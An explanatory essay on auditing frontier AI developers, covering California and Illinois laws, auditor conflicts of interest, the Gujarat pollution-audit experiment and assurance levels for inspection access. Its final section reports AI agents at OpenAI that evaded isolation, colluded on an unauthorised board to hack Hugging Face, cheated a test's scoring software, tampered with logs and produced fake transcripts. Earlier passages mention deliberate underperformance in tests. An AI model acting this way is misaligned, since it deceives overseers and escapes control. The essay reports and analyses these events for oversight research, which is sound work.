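Larkfield would first need an approved auditor. The companion law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Larkfield's audit would probably qualify, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

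To register, an auditor supplies its name, the laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of its services and its standard procedure. The law doesn't require the state to test the auditor's competence first, so registration doesn't show that the auditor is competent.

IVO designation is an optional higher grade. Applicants must show that they have qualified staff, can manage conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. They must also tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027, both earlier than the statutory deadlines. California may therefore have no IVOs until well into 2027.

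Larkfield would then hire the auditor, although neither law requires it to. The auditor may charge for its work, but an IVO's fee can't depend on the result. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to the audit who had a significant role at Larkfield in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

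Neither law gives the auditor a right to see anything. Larkfield and the auditor settle access between themselves, presumably in a contract. The auditor's report must state the scope, the results, possible remedies for each deficiency and whether Larkfield followed its internal safety rules. It must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, so if Larkfield withheld the test logs, anyone with the full report should be able to find out.

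The auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but Larkfield. AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep its records for ten years, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. IVOs must file annual reports with the agency and the legislature, but these cover the IVOs' methods, governance and funding, and need not include findings about particular companies. Larkfield could commission three audits and publicise only the most favourable, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance might limit how it described the result.

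### What the report is worth in court

Suppose a customer uses Larkfield's model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. Under Ball's proposal, a certified Larkfield would usually be protected. Under the original SB 813, the court would have started by presuming that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

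Mondaq takes this to mean that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but admits that the exact meaning is unclear. The clause doesn't specify which side the audit should help. If the report listed a weakness that Larkfield never fixed, the hospital would want to show it to the jury. A cautious legal department might decide it was safer not to commission an audit, especially when the benefit is so uncertain.

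The last stage is largely missing. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation, for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. AB 1405 lets the agency remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to contest the decision. Neither law sets an expiry date for a report or deals with reports by an auditor who is later removed. If the state removed Larkfield's auditor in 2030 for inventing results, Larkfield could go on displaying the 2029 report, and a customer would have to check the register to learn of the removal.

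### What a certificate does not assert

AB 1405 requires the auditor to sign and date one statement, declaring that it carried out the audit according to the law's requirements. The auditor would sign the same statement whether the report listed many failures or none, so a customer would learn very little about the auditor's findings from the phrase "independently audited under California law".

A proper certificate would go further and name a standard, a scope and a date. For example, a verifier might state that on 3 March 2029 it confirmed that Larkfield had run the biological tests in version 2 of its framework on version 4.1 of its model, and that the model had scored below the framework's threshold. A reader might easily take this to mean that Larkfield's AI is safe, but the certificate leaves a great deal open:

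- It doesn't cover version 4.2 of the model, which Larkfield released in April.
- It doesn't cover hacking, or any other danger outside the biological tests.
- It doesn't show that the threshold was sensible, since Larkfield may have raised it in version 2 to let the model through.
- It doesn't show that the misuse filter works, or that Larkfield was right to release the model.

The state's approval of the verifier doesn't fill these gaps. SB 813 requires the agency to publish a disclaimer of any endorsement of an AI system or model, and AB 1405 requires one for any endorsement of a registered auditor. An IVO's designation means the state judged the organisation competent and independent enough to do the work. Since IVOs propose their own metrics, two of them could examine the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, so a reader needs to know the method as well as the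 conclusion.

### Who has to undergo an audit

California's lawmakers have tried several times to make audits compulsory. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general. The legislature removed that requirement, along with similar ones in bills on healthcare AI and companion chatbots. Technology trade associations complained in a letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled standards for audits or auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the lack of an established profession might explain why the requirements failed. If so, the 2026 laws make sense as a first step, because they begin to build the profession before anyone has to use it. But auditors also need clients, and a voluntary scheme may not attract many.

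Illinois took the opposite course. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of developers of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a briefing on policy in Washington. The table compares SB 315 with California's laws, the Great American AI Act, which members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, and recommendations that Newsom's administration published in November. The Illinois and federal columns follow the committee's July analysis, except for the 2028 start date.

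| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 | Great American AI Act | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Law | Law | Discussion draft | Recommendations |
| **Who must undergo checks** | Nobody | Developers of large models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Major developers of advanced models |
| **Who does the checking** | Registered auditors, some also designated as IVOs | A third party that the developer retains | IVOs with a federal licence | IVOs with a state licence |
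| **Against what standard** | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework | The act's requirements, plus the adequacy of the framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
| **How often** | No set interval | Every year from 2028 | Twice a year | Throughout training, development and deployment |
| **Who sees the report** | The developer | The developer and state authorities; the public gets a summary | The developer and a federal centre, which publishes aggregate findings | State regulators, without redactions |
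| **Legal protection for the developer** | An audit counts as relevant evidence | None listed | None listed | None listed |

California has a system for approving verifiers, but developers don't have to use one. Illinois requires an audit without a comparable approval system. The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which will be hard to do if the trade associations are right that AI auditing has almost none. The auditor does get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the lead auditor must personally sign to certify the results.

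The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means writing, publishing and following its own framework. The audit should catch Larkfield if it skipped its biological tests, but would be much less useful if Larkfield ran every test and had quietly chosen an easy threshold. Under the federal draft, the verifier would also assess whether the framework was adequate, which addresses this problem more directly. However, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years.

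Publishing the verifier's opinion can also expose a weak standard. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that an evaluator should read a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's overall assessment of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish its concerns. Outsiders would then at least learn that an informed reader thought Larkfield's threshold was too high. Neither California's nor Illinois's law guarantees that they would.

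Connecticut has a pilot scheme, and the FRONTIER Act is a separate federal bill. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the companies promised to use internal controls and outside auditors, but that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

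### Federal approval without a published standard

The federal government already has a form of approval that doesn't involve a meaningful certificate. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Officials use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models qualify. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

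Ball argued later that month, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, that it had created compulsory licensing in practice. He wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be restricting GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. If he is right, permission to release a model showed only that officials had no objection at the time. Outsiders couldn't check the decision because there was no public standard to compare it with.

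This also matters for the Great American AI Act, under which the federal testing centre in the Commerce Department would license IVOs and review their audits. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A licence from such a body would be hard to trust, although a law that gave it the job might also give it more money and independence.

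### California's plan for compulsory verification

In his September order, Newsom also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether developers should have to let IVOs work inside their laboratories and whether IVOs should verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers publish. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment.

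UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which independent verification organisations (IVOs) would need a licence. IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked technical skill.

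Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report, and its proposal looks a lot like regulatory markets. The government sets the goals, licensed private bodies work out how to test for them, and developers must take part. But the report suggests that officials might assign evaluations to the verifiers instead of letting companies hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would stop Larkfield from choosing an easy verifier. It would also remove most of the market, because verifiers would no longer compete for developers' business. The state would then need another way to reward verifiers with better or cheaper methods.

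None of this is law. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature was due back on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon and considers a court challenge the bigger danger.

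## Whether a verifier paid by the developer will report failures

Under California's 2026 laws, Larkfield chooses its own auditor, pays it and receives the report. Companies in most industries hire their outside auditors this way. An auditor that reports a failure may lose the client, and one known for leniency may attract more clients.

### When it pays to pass a bad system

A verifier that cares only about money will pass a system it knows to be bad when

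*B* > *p* × *L*

Here *B* is the repeat business the verifier gains by passing the system instead of failing it, *p* is the chance that someone catches the false pass, and *L* is what the verifier then loses, such as its licence and its other clients.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield's auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year on the contract. It expects to keep the contract for three more years if it passes the model and to lose it at once if it doesn't, so *B* is $3 million. Getting caught giving a false pass would cost it $20 million. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, which is less than *B*, so the auditor gains from a false pass. At 20%, the expected loss is $4 million and the auditor does better to report the failure. Taking the choice of auditor away from Larkfield would also deter a false pass, because *B* would then be close to zero and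 the expected loss would exceed it even if the chance of getting caught were small.

For AI verifiers, both the chance that a false pass is discovered (*p*) and the verifier's loss if it is (*L*) may be low. A model with a dangerous weakness can go for years without causing visible harm, so a false pass may never be discovered unless someone repeats the verifier's work. A verifier also can't lose more than it has, so a small firm with one very large client has little to lose compared with that client's fees.

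Few auditors would consciously make this calculation, and many would give up a contract before signing a false report, but a developer can drop the strict ones. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares AI verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies could choose the agency most likely to rate their securities highly. There is some evidence that ratings depend on how much business an agency could lose. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

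### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also tested the effect of changing auditors' incentives. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to get an annual audit from an outside auditor that the factory hires and pays. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

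The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central pool |
| **Fee** | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
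| **Re-checks** | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings, without warning |

For the re-checks, staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also re-checked some of the ordinary plants without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

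At the ordinary plants, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. They put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of it, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

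The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But auditors under the new rules still reported far more particle readings just inside the limit than the re-checks found.

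Pollution also fell, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely high readings at plants not under the new rules account for part of the gap. Capping them reduces it by a third or more, though the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine. They attribute the larger cuts at the dirtiest plants to the regulator's penalties, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

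Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks all began together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and reported pollution then jumped. That suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but it was introduced for every plant under the new rules at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still profit from a reputation for leniency. The package lowered *B* and raised both *p* and *L*, and its results are not grounds for assuming that a reform with only one of its parts would achieve a similar effect.

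It also relied on repeatable measurements, which AI auditing often lacks. Two teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a large gap between them suggests a false report. A second auditor could similarly check from the logs whether Larkfield ran its biological tests. But if two auditors disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, that doesn't show that either of them lied.

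### Classification societies after the *Erika* and the *Prestige*

Shipping has the same conflict of interest, and its reformers left shipowners paying for their own inspections. Besides working for flag states, a classification society certifies that a ship's hull and structure meet the society's own rules, and insurers, charterers and cargo owners rely on that certificate. An owner unhappy with one society can try another, and Cariou and Wolff found in 2011 that ships in poor condition were more likely to switch societies repeatedly.

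De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* gives two tankers as examples of certificates that could not be trusted. The *Erika* sank in 1999 and polluted the French coast with oil. The *Prestige* began leaking off north-west Spain in 2002. Spain and Portugal refused it shelter, and it broke up in rough seas under tow, spilling 64,000 tons of oil. These losses showed that a ship could hold a valid certificate and still break apart. They don't prove that the classification societies were lenient with paying customers, since an honest surveyor can miss a weakness and the *Prestige* might have survived in a sheltered port.

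The European Union tightened its rules for classification societies after the *Erika* sank and again in 2009. Under the 2009 rules, the European Commission can fine a society or withdraw its recognition, and the societies had to set up an independent body to assess their quality systems. These reforms raised *p* and *L* in the inequality but changed *B* little.

Port state control does a similar job to the Gujarat re-checks, since its inspectors are not allowed to work for the classification societies whose certificates they check. It can also give shipowners who want to avoid inspections a reason to choose a strict society, because a ship can have a low risk profile only if its society has a high performance rating. AI developers get no comparable reward for choosing a strict verifier.

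De Bruyne argues that the threat of lawsuits could make societies more careful too. The evidence for this is mixed, but he cites one study of American hospitals in which preventable injuries to patients rose after states capped malpractice damages. For ships, the double role makes it harder to hold societies liable, in part because a society sued over work it did for a flag state may try to claim the state's immunity. A private verifier that did official work for an AI regulator might try the same defence unless the law ruled it out.

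### How AI evaluators pay their way

Most of the organisations that test advanced AI models are small nonprofits. There are a few dozen in the world, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. One of the best known, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

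METR doesn't take money from AI developers. Its listed donors include charitable foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It also turns down donations from employees of the leading AI companies. That policy seems to have become stricter, because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees within limits. OpenAI did not pay METR when two METR employees and a contractor examined how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

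Refusing fees doesn't reduce *B* to zero, because developers control other things that evaluators need. METR gets a good deal of free use of their models and works with some that are not public. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

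Developers also decide how long an evaluator gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and ended up with four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time and disclosed this. Other evaluators told Axios that they now sometimes get days where they used to get weeks. An honest evaluator may report no failures because it ran out of time to find them.

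Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have had to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A fee that doesn't cover the cost of a proper test encourages an evaluator to skip it, as the prices in Gujarat suggest.

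Anthropic, by contrast, is paying for evaluators directly. In September 2026, it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would be embedded in the company as evaluators. Anthropic said it was funding them itself because the work was urgent, but that pooled or government money would be better in the long run. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe a similar mix of roles at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. There is no evidence that Accenture has been lenient with Anthropic, but according to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not mention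 the potential conflict.

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who often know where the problems are. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote, in a post CNBC quoted, that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

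### Changing who chooses, pays and checks the verifier

Random assignment would stop Larkfield from rewarding a lenient verifier with another contract. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for a similar reason, to keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. But the Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year, all of which did the same kind of job. There are a few dozen AI evaluators, and because they specialise, far fewer can test a model for biological risk. Larkfield would soon draw the same names again. Each new verifier would also have to learn how the company works. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, which would save effort but give the two sides longer to grow friendly.

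Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors who pool their money can face antitrust problems, and assessors would rotate between companies. This would stop a developer from choosing and directly paying its own assessor, but the fund would still depend on the industry for money. If contributions were voluntary, companies that disliked the fund's assessors could threaten to leave together. A compulsory levy or government funding would remove that threat, although a verifier that depends on the government may hesitate to fail a company the government favours.

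People also move between developers and verifiers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so that an auditor can't assess a company they have just left or go straight to work for one they have just assessed. The field is so small that this would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before founding METR in 2022, and a 12-month rule would have kept her away from OpenAI's models for most of METR's first year. A waiting period may also be too short to remove the conflict, because former employees can still hold shares in the company that they can't yet sell. Requiring people to disclose these shares, or to stay out of audits of that company until they have sold them, would target the conflict more precisely.

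Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate poor audits and fine those responsible. An AI version could withdraw a lax verifier's accreditation. Weil doubts that this solves the problem. He argues that private verification is attractive because governments lack expertise, and that a public body able to second-guess the verifiers would need the same expertise. If the government could reliably build such a body, it would have much less need for private verifiers.

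His argument is stronger on skill than on scale. The re-checkers in Gujarat had to be as competent as the auditors, but they repeated only a fifth of the readings. A small public team that reran a random sample of AI tests could raise *p* considerably without redoing all of the verifier's work. The team would need the same access to the models as the original verifier, and a developer that can refuse the verifier access can presumably refuse the team too.

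### Making an insurer the verifier

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurers do the verifying. An insurer pays in claims if it underestimates a developer's risk and loses the customer to a cheaper rival if it overestimates it. Insurers could hire the same specialists as any other verifier, and they have a reason to keep watching the developer because their money is at risk for as long as the policy runs. They could also make cover conditional on the developer fixing a safety problem. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil would add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

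Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand a safe one. Larkfield's customers have less reason to care if its model helps someone attack a hospital they don't use.

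Insurers have very little history for pricing such an attack. Weil answers that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before those had a record of losses, and that they can charge more when a risk is hard to judge, which would reward developers for being open. Annual policies, with a new review whenever a developer starts a major training run or releases a much more capable model, would help premiums keep up with the technology. He also accepts that bearing the risk isn't enough by itself to make an insurer careful. The developer has to keep a share of the losses, and the insurer needs enough capital to pay the rest.

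The hardest problem, as Weil concedes, is that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But an insurer with $5 billion in capital can't lose more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. It has almost no financial reason to investigate the other 99.5% of the expected harm, so for that part it is in much the same position as an auditor working for a fee.

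This still leaves room for insurance, because SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, and insurers regularly pay out more than that after a hurricane. For larger losses, Weil suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, or having the government cover part of it. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

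Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as guarding a model against theft and containing it during tests, largely protect against extreme losses too. This is plausible for a model that escapes its test environment, because small escapes cause claims that an insurer would want to prevent. It is less convincing for a model misused to make biological weapons. If such misuse rarely led to small claims, an insurer could go years without losing money over Larkfield's biological tests and would have little reason to check their quality.

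## What an inspector can establish at each level of access

Even a verifier with no reason to please Larkfield can report only on what Larkfield lets it see. With an ordinary customer's account, it can ask the model questions. With the test logs, it can check whether Larkfield ran the tests it describes, and if the verifier's own staff watched the tests, it doesn't have to trust the logs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale based on these differences, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit report can tell how far to rely on it.

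### The four levels

The levels differ in how long auditors work and how much of the model and the company they can examine. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model requests and reads its responses. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Gray-box access is between the two.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
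|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access to systems** | Black-box, to several versions of a model, with the option of switching off its safety filters | Gray-box, with samples of training and test logs | White-box, to every model, with training data and detailed logs | Tamper-evident records across all the infrastructure |
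| **Access to the company** | Written statements, an organisation chart, a few key staff | Internal safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | Full access for several separately chosen teams, with visits at short notice |
| **What auditors can find** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Sloppiness; selective reporting of results; rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
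| **What they can miss** | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| **Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026** | Already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Possibly late 2027, with investment |
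| **Rough cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few companies closest to the state of the art.

They also say that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may find errors but are less likely to find fraud. This follows from what the auditors assume. At AAL-1, they accept most of the company's formal statements. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but they still assume that the records they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors can look anywhere, so they only have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

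Some existing work reaches AAL-1 or comes close. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups test early versions of its models with their own methods before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR broader access, which included their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, such as how they monitored their own use of AI. But each developer approved which parts of that information METR could disclose.

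### Larkfield's declaration at each level

Larkfield declares that its model passed the biological-risk tests in its published framework and that all traffic goes through a misuse filter.

At AAL-1, the inspectors have a few weeks to switch off the filter and put their own biology questions to the model. If it gives serious help with a weapon, they have shown that it is dangerous, whatever Larkfield's tests found. If it doesn't, they can report that they found no evidence of this ability in three weeks with the methods they used. They can't confirm that Larkfield ran its own tests as written, because they have only Larkfield's documents and statements.

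They then switch the filter back on and send forbidden requests. If the filter blocks them, it works on the route the inspectors used. But Larkfield's claim covers "all traffic", and the company may run an unfiltered version of the model, either customised for a large customer or used internally by its own engineers. The filter may also miss a harmful project that someone splits across several conversations. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an auditor's mistake of treating a test of one part as a test of the whole.

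At AAL-2, the inspectors can rerun a sample of Larkfield's biological tests and see whether they get the same scores. They can also read a sample of the logs, talk to the people who ran the tests, and look inside the model for signs that it underperformed on purpose. If Larkfield ran the tests five times and reported only the best result, the inspectors would probably find out from the logs or the staff, unless Larkfield had deleted the logs and the staff kept quiet.

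The filter is harder to check by sampling. Suppose 40 routes lead to the model, two of them bypass the filter, and the inspectors test eight routes at random. The chance that they miss both bypasses is 32/40 × 31/39, or about 64%. Even if they test half the routes, they will miss both about 24% of the time. So at AAL-2 the inspectors could truthfully report that every route they tested had a working filter, even though Larkfield's claim about all traffic was false.

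At AAL-3, the inspectors have the authority to examine every route instead of sampling, and they can monitor the live service automatically. If an engineer turned the filter off for a weekend, the monitoring should record it. The inspectors also follow major decisions as Larkfield makes them, so they can watch it test its next model instead of reconstructing the tests from records.

One of the main tools at this level is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power to reveal work it hasn't disclosed. It suits large training runs because they use so much. A biology test with a few hundred questions uses so little that Larkfield could probably run it again and delete the result without leaving a visible gap in the accounts. Inspectors would have to be there when it happened or find evidence in logs and internal messages.

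AAL-4 is for a verifier who assumes that Larkfield will take every chance to cheat. Several teams work separately, make unannounced visits, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They could rule out any unfiltered copy of the model running on Larkfield's hardware, even one Larkfield had tried to hide. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and intend it for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

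### The access each kind of claim needs

Applying the levels to the five kinds of claim in a developer's declaration gives roughly this picture:

| Kind of claim | Access needed | Lowest level that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The public website | None needed |
| The developer followed a procedure | Test logs, reruns of the tests, staff interviews | AAL-2 if the developer is honest, AAL-3 or AAL-4 if it may not be |
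| A safeguard is running | The live system and a complete list of routes into it | AAL-1 for one route, AAL-3 for all of them |
| The system has a given property | The model without its safeguards, its internals, and enough time and skill | AAL-1 to show that an ability is present, AAL-2 for better evidence that it is absent |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The developer's reasoning and its records of the decision | AAL-2 to see how the developer decided; no level settles whether it was right |

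Deeper access helps most with claims about procedure, because an inspector who sees enough of the company can find out what the staff did. It helps less with a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. White-box access gives inspectors better tools for bringing the ability out, but they could still fail where a more skilled team would succeed. For a claim that the risk is acceptable, inspectors with deeper access can see whether the people who approved the release saw the bad results and what they said about them.

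### Six days inside OpenAI

Real investigations don't correspond exactly to one level of access. After OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its internal records. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment on 29 July, and the researchers published their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

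OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of only six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI also set the terms and confined the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into other systems for two months by then.

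The report still ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for the one OpenAI published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their apparent aim was to learn how the software scoring their hacking test worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the results, and also tried to tamper with logs.

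Brundage and colleagues' levels address whether a company might deceive its auditors, but in this case the AI systems under investigation had interfered with the evidence. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined were fake. An auditor at an honest company could therefore read a false record that no employee had written or knew about.

The researchers also had far more material than three people could read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis, which used models similar to those in the incident, was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

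These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The main finding, that hundreds of agents worked together on an attack, is well supported. OpenAI's own report described an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which a company has no reason to invent about itself. The exact counts and the explanation of the agents' motives depend more on the AI analysis. The researchers are least able to rule out other events, because they couldn't establish in six days that they had seen every relevant record. Their report also mostly leaves out the earlier weeks, which OpenAI's report covers in less depth.

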